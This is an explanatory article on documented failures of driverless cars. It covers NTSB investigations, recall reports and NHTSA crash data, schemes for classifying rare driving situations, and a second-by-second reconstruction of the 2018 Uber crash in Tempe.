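# Kinds of rarity in documented driverless vehicle failures

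## What counts as a driverless failure, and who documents it?

A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel because an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all of the driving while it is on. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, had about 3,000 such cars in late 2025. People often attribute a driverless car's failure to a rare situation, one the system had seldom or never encountered. These situations have little in common. A car may encounter an object it does not recognise, a familiar object in an odd place, or a traffic rule that does not make clear what it should do, or it may have to act in the seconds after a collision. More driving data would help with some of these situations far more than with others.

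The failures can be undramatic. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm, the folding sign that orders other traffic to wait. The car hit nobody, and the police wrote no ticket. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to software that could classify a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, or another vehicle with priority, and move it out of the way. The car had evidently detected the bus, since it slowed down, so the error came later in the process between sensing and braking.

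### From sensor to brake

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed public description of one such chain. The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber was testing the system in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Suppose a cyclist is riding some way ahead of one of Uber's test cars, in the lane to its left.

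The car's main sensors were lidar, radar and cameras. A lidar unit on the roof timed the reflections of laser pulses to measure the distance to objects in every direction, out to more than 100 meters. Eight radars measured distance with radio waves and reached 180 meters in a narrow beam. Eleven cameras supplied images, which the system also used to read signs and traffic lights.

The perception system detects, classifies and tracks objects around the car. Uber's system merged the data from the three kinds of sensor, calculated each object's heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

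Prediction then estimates where each detected object will go next. For our cyclist, the system used the object's class to suggest a goal (a bicycle in a travel lane will probably continue along it) and estimated its motion from its tracking history, the record of its past positions. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other". It assumed the object was stationary and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

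Planning sets the car's own path and speed. Uber's cars started from a route on a map the company had made in advance, and they adjusted the plan as objects appeared. As long as the cyclist's predicted path stayed in the left lane, the car could keep its plan. If the predicted path crossed the car's, the car would slow or steer, usually gently.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 meters per second squared, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 meters per second cubed. Because the company worried about false alarms, its software then waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the person in the driver's seat took over. A car at 45 mph travels about 20 meters in that second, and it needs roughly another 42 meters to stop if it brakes as hard as the two limits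 allow.

A mistake early in this chain affects the later steps. If the system misclassifies a road user, it also gets that road user's goal and predicted path wrong, and the planning software may then work as designed and still cause a failure. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to the middle of the chain, where a software release had changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

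Developers also limit the conditions in which the chain has to work. These conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, make up the system's operational design domain. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads, but not highways, at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage away from the mapped routes, but the NTSB found that the weather limits depended on the human operator. The domain matters to any argument about rarity because a developer that includes night driving on city streets has to account for even the rare things that appear there at night.

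A driverless car needs a fallback when its software cannot determine what to do. One is remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give the car information or guidance without continuously driving it. Remote driving is a separate arrangement, and it has also led to crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described a Tesla crash report labeled as a remote-operator collision. The car can also stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a system is meant to reach after a fault or crash, though it may not be the least risky state available. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, recalled its software in 2023 because a car might pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put.

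### Driverless, supervised and assisted cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. Systems at Level 3 and above count as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 4 example is Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. It has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Investigation AQ26002* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

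Many cars on the road fall between these cases, such as test cars in which an ADS does all the driving while a safety operator watches it. Uber's car in Tempe was one of these when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in March 2018. The crash belongs in the record even though the NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The ADS did all the detection, classification and prediction without the operator's help, and it had control until the operator touched the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber also intended it to become a Level 4 system, and NHTSA's definition of an ADS includes prototypes, whether or not a safety operator is present. However, Uber had designed the software to rely on the operator in an emergency, which would not have been possible in a car built to run empty.

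Driver-assistance crashes are poor evidence of what a driverless car cannot handle, for two reasons. First, a Level 2 system requires the driver to notice hazards and react to them, so a crash may reflect the driver's inattention as much as any limit of the software, and investigators have to separate the two causes. Second, investigators have less information about these crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points to two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when NTSB investigators called.

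A driverless failure is better understood as unsafe or unlawful driving by the ADS than as a crash. In September 2026, another car ran into the back of a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Atlanta, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a copy of the company's report to NHTSA. Nothing in that account suggests that the ADS drove badly. Some serious failures involve no impact. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* describes federal pressure on developers over cars that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

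### Investigations, permits and commissioned reviews

NTSB investigations document single events in the most detail. In one 20-month investigation, Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of what its sensors had recorded, which they used to build a timeline in tenths of a second. The NTSB looks for probable causes and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An investigation of one crash also cannot establish how often the same failure happens elsewhere.

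Companies sometimes commission their own reviews. Uber did so after the Tempe crash, and Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy after its 2023 crash. These reviewers can get access to staff and internal messages that outsiders would struggle to obtain, but the company pays them and sets the questions. The recommendations the NTSB listed from Uber's review were to appoint senior people for safety and training and to build a formal system for managing risk. These management recommendations help explain how the company worked, but they reveal little about why its software misjudged a pedestrian.

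State permits show what regulators were willing to allow, but requirements differ widely between states. By late 2019 California had issued testing permits to 62 developers, while Arizona had no approval process that included a safety review. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Such a suspension is good evidence that officials had lost confidence in a company, but it may not identify a technical cause, and this evidence is unavailable in states without permits.

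### Recall reports

In a recall report, filed under Part 573 of US rules, a company describes a safety defect, its history and its remedy. Despite the name, the cars may never go back to a workshop. Waymo had sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected systems by November 17, 2025, more than three weeks before it filed its recall report.

These filings can explain a mechanism that no bystander could have worked out. Waymo identified the faulty software release, dated August 20, 2025, and the change in it that led cars to move off too soon. But the manufacturer writes the report and chooses how to describe the defect and its risk. It also decides which events to group together, based on their software cause, so a recall can cover events that look nothing alike and leave out others that look the same. Waymo listed 12 traffic citations tied to this fault. That figure would not include a car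 that passed a stopped school bus for some other reason, so it doesn't measure how often Waymo's cars passed school buses.

A problem can also persist after a company reports fixing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over incidents involving school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

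### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The broadest source is the crash reports that NHTSA has required from named companies since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the ADS was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

A company must report a crash involving an automated driving system (ADS) within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". It reports less serious ADS crashes the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that sum, it must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The rules for Level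 2 systems are looser, since a tow-away alone does not trigger a report and no monthly reports are required.

The 30-second window includes some crashes that happened while a human was driving. In New Orleans in September 2026, a Waymo test driver took over on a street narrowed by debris and then hit a fire hydrant. Waymo reported the crash even though the ADS was off at impact, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*.

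NHTSA's original 2021 order was stricter. It allowed one day to report the most serious crashes and set no minimum for property damage, so a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new threshold rather than better driving. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to widen or narrow the current rules and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year.

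NHTSA's data cover many crashes but give little information about each. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where it publishes the data, the agency warns that companies must file reports before they have verified the facts and that several reports may describe one crash. Companies do not have to state how many miles their cars have driven, so one company may report more crashes than another only because it has a larger fleet.

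Redactions are a bigger obstacle to learning what kind of situation a car failed in. A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. The last two would show whether the developer had planned for the situation and what was unusual about it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) gives an example from driver assistance, in which two Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes and Tesla redacted the reasons. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be treated as confidential.

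Most near misses are not publicly reported. NHTSA declined in 2026 to require reports of them, citing the burden on companies. In NHTSA's *Investigation PE23018* (2025), which examined how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, the company identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which were collisions. Many of the other 1,108 may have been trivial, but a crash database would have included none of them.

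Events without a collision tend to reach regulators only when somebody happens to see them. In October 2026, NHTSA began assessing a claim that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Investigation DP26010* (2026) lists no crashes, only a petition from a member of the public with three video links. The Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus left even less evidence. Waymo's own monitoring detected the event, which became public because the company later included it in a recall report.

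## In what ways can a driving situation be rare?

A situation can be rare on the road, where cars seldom encounter it. It can be rare in the data, if the developer trained the software on few or no examples like it. It can also be absent from the design, if the developer gave the system no category for the thing ahead or no rule for dealing with it.

How rare a driving situation is depends on whose driving is counted. A situation that a single driver meets once in ten years may come up every day in a fleet of thousands. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition of "rare" that takes this into account, in which a rare case occurs only occasionally, but often across a fleet at full scale.

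How rare a situation is in the data depends on what the developer collected. Fog is common on many roads, but Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, contains no bad weather. Fog would be new to software trained only on those images.

A driving situation can be rare in the sense that it is absent from the system's design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the developers left out of the specification. The system then has no appropriate way to process the sign, no matter how sharp its cameras are.

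A situation can be common on the road and still be missing from a system's design. Suppose an ambulance crew on a call stops in the lane on a street with a solid center line. The cars behind have to cross the line to get past, although the marking forbids it. Rösch and colleagues describe this as easy for a human driver and challenging for an automated one. It probably happens every day in a large city, and any big collection of street images will include plenty of ambulances and solid lines. But if the designers programmed the system never to cross a solid line, with no exceptions, it will wait behind the ambulance. Adding more pictures of ambulances would not teach it when to cross. A system that learns by copying human drivers might pick up the exception from recordings, so the value of more data depends partly on how the developer built the system.

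### Sorting by what the sensors pick up

Engineers usually call rare driving situations corner cases or edge cases. A German and American specification from 2019, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), distinguishes the two terms. In an edge case, an extreme value or the mere presence of something challenges the system. In a corner case, the system is challenged by a rare combination of two or more conditions that it could handle separately. Many researchers use "corner case" for both.

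Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases into five levels:

- **Pixel level:** part or all of the image is faulty, for example because of dead pixels, a leaf on the windshield or glare from a low sun.
- **Domain level:** the whole setting changes, as when software trained in a city meets country roads or snow.
- **Object level:** something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear or a person on crutches.
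- **Scene level:** familiar things appear in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree on the street or a crowd of demonstrators.
- **Scenario level:** the difficulty only shows over a series of images, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked trailer.

The levels run from the easiest to the hardest to detect, in theory, with a camera. They do not rank situations by danger or frequency. Breitenstein and colleagues even list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, because it contains an unusual number of cars.

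Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, propose to define corner cases by the training data instead of by examples that people find unusual. They point out that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams, so a jam is hardly a corner case for those systems.

In their definition, *x* is a new image (or other sensor reading), *y* is its correct label, and *P* is the distribution of images and labels in the training data. The image is a corner case if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, meaning that the training data contain almost nothing like that image with that label. There are two ways for this to happen:

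- In a **semantic** corner case, the meaning is new. The image as a whole looks familiar, but part of it shows something that the training labels do not cover, so *P*(*y*) ≈ 0. A bear on an otherwise normal street is an example.
- In a **co-variate** corner case, the appearance is new. The labels are familiar, so *P*(*y*) > 0, but the image as a whole looks unlike the training images, so *P*(*x*) ≈ 0. Fog on a normal street is an example.

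With this approach, software can estimate rarity without a person deciding what counts as strange. Schmidt and colleagues trained models on Cityscapes and tested whether a detector could tell foggy street images from clear ones. Given one of each, it would rank the foggy image as more unusual about 68% of the time in light fog and 98.5% of the time in the thickest fog. One model also labeled the parts of the image better in light fog, where it scored 75.8, than in thick fog, where it scored 68.5. Rarity in the data is therefore a matter of degree, and the images the detector missed most often were also the ones that harmed labeling least.

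The definition works less well for familiar things in odd places. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an unusual location may be a corner case only for a model that relies on location. They also leave situations that unfold over time to future work. A child hidden behind a parked car does not appear in any image, so the system has to slow down based on prior information about parked cars and children.

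Here, a situation stops being a corner case once the training set covers it, so more data fixes corner cases almost by definition. That is reasonable for fog but would be misleading for the ambulance, where images may be plentiful and what is missing is a decision about the solid line.

### Sorting by what the developer knows

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. It distinguishes performance insufficiencies, which are technical limits such as a sensor with too short a range, from insufficiencies of specification, which are gaps or mistakes in what the developers asked the system to do. Either kind of weakness can have no effect until a "triggering condition" exposes it, such as a road sign that an emergency braking system mistakes for a vehicle ahead.

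The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behavior in the system under study, so the same scenario can be hazardous for one company's car and harmless for another's. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) write in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the standard expects developers to change the design until known hazardous scenarios are acceptably unlikely to cause hazardous behavior, and to test widely enough to show that the risk from unknown ones is low. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

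In this scheme, "unknown" means unknown to the developer, so a hazardous scenario can be common and still unknown if nobody has looked for it. The number of scenarios in each group is also a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't account for how often each one occurs or how much harm it does. A scenario can also become known without becoming safe, as happened with Waymo and school buses.

The four groups do not record what the developer failed to know, which could be an object, an arrangement of objects or the right response to a police officer's signal. The standard's two kinds of weakness, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, come closer to a cause. This distinction helps with the question about data, because more driving may reveal an incomplete requirement, but somebody still has to write the missing part.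 ISO is now revising the standard, and the revision reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

### Where rules and collisions fit in

In the camera-based schemes, traffic rules appear mainly in examples of other people breaking them. One of Breitenstein and colleagues' scenario-level examples is a driver who runs a stop sign. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which uses a version of the levels by Florian Heidecker and colleagues, also gives a person breaking a traffic rule as a scenario-level example.

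Breitenstein and colleagues treat changes in the rules for the automated car itself as visual changes. They class a trip from continental Europe to Britain, where traffic keeps left, as a domain shift, along with heavy snow. They class a construction site with many extra signs as a case of familiar objects in unusual numbers. Even if the car recognized every sign at that site correctly, its planning software would still have to determine which ones to obey.

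Rösch and colleagues cover traffic rules more explicitly. They sort unusual movements in traffic by the part of the driver, human or machine, that caused them, such as perception, decision making, the execution of a maneuver, or knowledge, which includes traffic rules. Combining these causes with the data an observer would need to notice the problem gives 31 categories. Most of their rule examples involve a mistake about a settled rule, such as a U-turn where a sign forbids it. The exception is the ambulance example, in which the car has to break a rule to drive sensibly.

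Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *ExceptionDrive*, a benchmark that uses image editing to insert hazards into real street scenes and tests whether planning software avoids them. One family of tasks is called "Signal and Rule Conflict". They argue that sorting hazards by object is not enough, because a car may need to stop for, yield to or drive around the same vehicle, depending on where that vehicle is. The seven planners they tested entered the danger area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes.

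Rule conflicts make up only 3.6% of the 3,181 scenes in that benchmark, partly because they need particular junctions and traffic lights. Luo and colleagues also rejected any scene in which the inserted hazard would create an ambiguous conflict for the planner. That makes scoring easier, since a path either enters the marked area or doesn't. But it excludes situations the rules don't settle, so the benchmark tests whether software follows the rules in cases where it is clear how they apply.

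None of these schemes has a category for what a car does after it hits something, although a car that has just hit somebody still has to decide whether to move. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* treats a car accident as something for the camera to recognize. Rösch and colleagues treat a collision as a spike in acceleration that helps an observer find the unusual movement. The six families in *ExceptionDrive* all concern hazards that the car has yet to reach. ISO defines a minimal risk condition, but its definition of the fallback that leads there covers failures, detected weaknesses and potentially hazardous behavior without mentioning collisions. The omission is understandable because the schemes are meant to help cars avoid crashes.

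### Deriving categories from failure logs

Researchers have begun to use software to find the categories. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used a model that can interpret video to explain the cause of each failure from a recording. A language model then grouped the explanations without predefined categories, named the groups and assigned each failure to the groups that fitted best.

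The method was first tested on kitchen robots, where it recovered all eight kinds of failure that experts had already defined. Its explanations of individual failures were less reliable. Another language model judged that they agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones.

The driving data were 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving cars with human drivers, because no logs of driverless failures were publicly available. The resulting groups included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes, and they closely matched a crash typology from the US Department of Transportation. This match is encouraging for the method, but the groups mostly describe how a crash looks from the front of a car. For example, a video of a Waymo car passing a school bus would not have revealed the software's mistake.

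Categories found this way can still help developers decide what data to collect. In a test with a simulated indoor robot, Gupta and colleagues gathered 40,000 extra training samples from places like those where it was known to fail, such as near blank walls and thin objects. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with a fall to 34% when the same number of samples was spread evenly around the building. The researchers caution that no single set of categories is correct and that the models can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

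### Four kinds of rarity and a test for them

Sorting failures by which fact the system got wrong helps show whether more driving data would have prevented them. The relevant fact is the one whose correct handling would have prevented the harm if everything else about the car, the road and the people on it had stayed the same.

- **Novel object:** the missing fact is what the thing is. It fits none of the categories that the system was built or trained to recognise, and a suitable category would have led the car to avoid it. A bear could be an example.
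- **Unusual configuration:** the missing fact is how familiar things fit together. The system has a category for each of them but assumes something false about where they appear, how they connect or how they move. A tree lying across a street could be an example.
- **Rule ambiguity:** the missing fact is which rule or instruction the car should follow. The rules may conflict, a person may override them, or they may not settle the matter. The system may have detected everything correctly, as with the ambulance and the solid line.
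- **Post-crash behavior:** the missing fact is what happened in the collision or what the car should do next. The harm, or some additional harm, comes after the impact.

A system may have a category for pedestrians but fail to apply it because somebody is walking in an unexpected place. This failure involves an unusual configuration rather than a novel object, since a mistaken label does not make an object novel.

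Some failures meet the test for more than one kind of rarity. Rösch and colleagues describe a driver who fails to yield to another car after being blinded by the low winter sun. One could blame the sun, the driver's eyesight or a lack of caution, and they suggest giving such a case several categories. This suits a database, but assigning each failure one main kind makes it easier to ask what would have prevented the harm.

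Two rules settle most overlaps. First, harm from the impact and harm after it count as separate failures, even if they happen seconds apart. Second, each failure is classified by the earliest error between sensor and brake whose correction alone would have prevented it. A case is disputed if correcting a later error would also have prevented the failure, or if the public evidence leaves the earliest such error unclear.

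By these rules, none of the main documented failures is an undisputed case of a novel object:

| Documented failure | Kind | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a woman pushing a bicycle, Tempe, 2018 | Unusual configuration | Yes: the software kept changing her classification |
| Cruise car hits the back of an articulated bus, San Francisco, 2023 | Unusual configuration | No |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian after hitting her, San Francisco, 2023 | Post-crash behavior | No |
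| Two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck, Phoenix, 2023 | Unusual configuration | No |
| Waymo car hits a utility pole in an alley, Phoenix, 2024 | Unusual configuration | Yes: a pole in an alley is hardly unusual |
| Waymo cars hit gates and chains, recall of 2025 | Novel object | Yes: gates and chains are everyday things |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, recall of 2025 | Rule ambiguity | Yes: the law was clear, but the software misjudged who was in the way |
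| Robotaxis drive into closed freeway lanes | Unusual configuration | Yes: a closure also overrides the usual lane rules |

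## Do driverless cars fail because they meet objects they do not recognise?

In the public record, driverless cars seldom fail only because they do not recognise an object. The best-known possible example is the 2018 Tempe crash, in which Uber's software repeatedly misclassified a woman pushing a bicycle, changing her label several times. But the car had detected her more than five seconds before it hit her, and the changing labels did so much harm because the software discarded information each time. In later failures involving chains, gates, a delivery robot and floodwater, either the car had identified the hazard well enough or nobody outside the company knows how the car classified it.

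### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right lane at about 45 mph. The road was dry and had working street lights. A 49-year-old woman had left the wide central median and was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 meters farther on. The median had signs prohibiting crossing there, but it also had a decorative strip of brick that looked like a footpath.

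The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was a little over 100 meters away. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her from then on and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
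| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

To calculate an object's speed from its position, software needs at least two positions and the time between them. Uber's system took these positions from the object's tracking history, but whenever the object's classification changed, the prediction software ignored that history and started again.

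The radar estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. The system first lost that information 0.4 seconds later, when the lidar detected her and the system treated her as a new, unknown object with no history or measurable speed. It classed her as "other" and assumed she was standing still, as it did for everything in that class.

When a label lasted for a moment, the prediction changed but did not improve. The software combined whatever history it had with its assumption that vehicles and bicycles keep to their lane. At a normal walking pace, the pedestrian would have moved about 40 centimeters in the 0.3 seconds between the second and third "vehicle" readings, and about 14 centimeters in the 0.1 seconds after the first "bicycle" reading. Those sideways movements were probably too small to outweigh the assumption that she was traveling with the traffic.

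The software therefore wrongly treated her as either an object parked in the next lane or one driving along it, switching between the two. Neither would get in the car's way, so neither called for braking. The car was slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software again classified her as a stationary unknown object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Three tenths of a second later, it classified her as a bicycle in the car's lane, calculated that the car could no longer steer around her, and registered an emergency.

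### Why the car did not brake hard

Avoiding her at that point would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, which triggered Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking. If the situation had not improved after that second, and it had not, the car could brake up to its limits only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

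The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel just before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

These two rules made the crash worse, but removing them would probably not have prevented it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her in the low or mid 30s mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits. The gain is small because Uber also capped how quickly the braking could build up. At 5 meters per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, so it would have hit her before reaching it.

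After the crash Uber raised that cap to 20 meters per second cubed. With the higher cap and no waiting period, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low 20s, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. But to avoid hitting her, the car would have had to determine sooner that she was crossing.

### The claim about crosswalks

A common account of the crash is that Uber's software could classify people as pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk. This claim comes from the NTSB, which wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not allow for jaywalkers.

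The same investigators described the software's rules in more detail elsewhere, and those details don't support the stronger claim. Crosswalks mattered when the software assigned a goal to someone it had already classified as a pedestrian. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross mid-block, as long as it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document on the car's software from the same investigation, sets out the same rule.

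The woman never benefited from this provision because the system never gave her the label. The reason is harder to establish. Every classification after the first came from the lidar, and the outline of a person walking beside a bicycle does not fully fit either category. The cameras may have helped little, since she wore a dark coat, the bicycle's wheels had no reflectors, and she becomes visible in the recorded video only about two seconds before impact. This is a guess, and the NTSB did not trace the error inside the classifier.

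The software had a category that fitted her, but it kept changing her label and lost its memory of her when the label changed.

### Was she a rare object?

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators, including the one in the car that night, told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the automated driving system was in control. The company's training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for people stepping into the road.

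In June 2018 the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on about 150 meters of the avenue. A musical event nearby probably raised those figures, and they don't show how many people crossed the road. A person crossing at night with a bicycle, side-on to the car, would have been less common than a person on foot. The NTSB does not report how often the fleet had met that combination, so it may well have been rare in Uber's training data, but a car driving in a city should expect it.

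The Volvo SUV had left the factory with an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three variations it hit her at less than 10 mph.

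This result is better evidence about braking than about recognition. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo's engineers also specified the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time. The test does show how much an ordinary production car could achieve in the final second and a half if it braked hard.

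Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this newer version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. The sensors had therefore captured enough information to identify her.

The result calls for caution because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers knew which crash the new software would be tested on. The new version also contained several changes, so the result does not show which one helped most.

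### The probable cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. When police later drove the same car toward a colleague with a bicycle under the same lighting, the driver could see the colleague from nearly 200 meters away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

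The board also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's limited oversight. The board found that Uber had not adequately managed the limitations it expected its software to have. The company knew the system was unfinished and used a person as the safeguard, then reduced the crew from two people to one several months before the crash.

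Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had made several changes to the car:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only soften a crash.
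- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while the ADS was driving, after Uber moved its radars to another frequency.

Uber also put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms at the low speeds of the Pittsburgh loop after it removed the one-second wait.

None of these changes depended on the fleet driving more miles. More recordings of people with bicycles might have made the labels steadier, but would not have changed the rule that discarded an object's history. Under the test that separates the four kinds of rarity, the case best fits unusual configuration, because the software had categories for people and bicycles but wrongly predicted that this person with a bicycle would follow the lane. That classification is disputable, since either steadier labels or keeping the object's history might have been enough.

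### Naming a thing and noticing that it is there

The Tempe software had a category for unknown objects, which some classifiers lack. A typical classifier gives each of its categories a score and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If *s* is the score for a category, its share is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose that a classifier knows only vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and that a delivery robot produces scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. The formula makes it 63% vehicle, 23% pedestrian and 14% bicycle. These figures compare the three options with each other. They don't measure whether any of the options is right, and the robot has to be something on the list.

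A detector can also miss an unfamiliar object entirely. Many detectors learn from images in which people have drawn boxes around certain kinds of objects, and everything outside the boxes counts as background. If nobody drew boxes around mattresses, the detector has in effect learned to treat a mattress as part of the road.

Adding an "other" category helps with both problems, but the software still needs a sensible way to respond to the objects in it. Such a mixed group has no typical way of moving, so Uber's designers assumed that its members did not move, which is true of a fallen box but not of a person the software has failed to identify. A more cautious design would have assumed that an unknown object might move and slowed the car until measurements showed otherwise.

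Engineers can also have the car detect occupied space without naming what occupies it. Roboticists have used this method, known as an occupancy grid, since the 1980s. The software divides the area around the car into small cells and estimates for each one the probability that something solid is in it. A laser pulse that bounces back from a cell makes it more likely that the cell is occupied, and a pulse that passes through makes it less likely. The update is a multiplication:

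new odds = old odds × *P*(reading | occupied) / *P*(reading | empty)

If a sensor reading is four times as likely when a cell is occupied as when it is empty, one such reading raises the odds that the cell is occupied from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second independent reading of the same kind raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The software can do this calculation without identifying the object as a person, a sofa or an ostrich.

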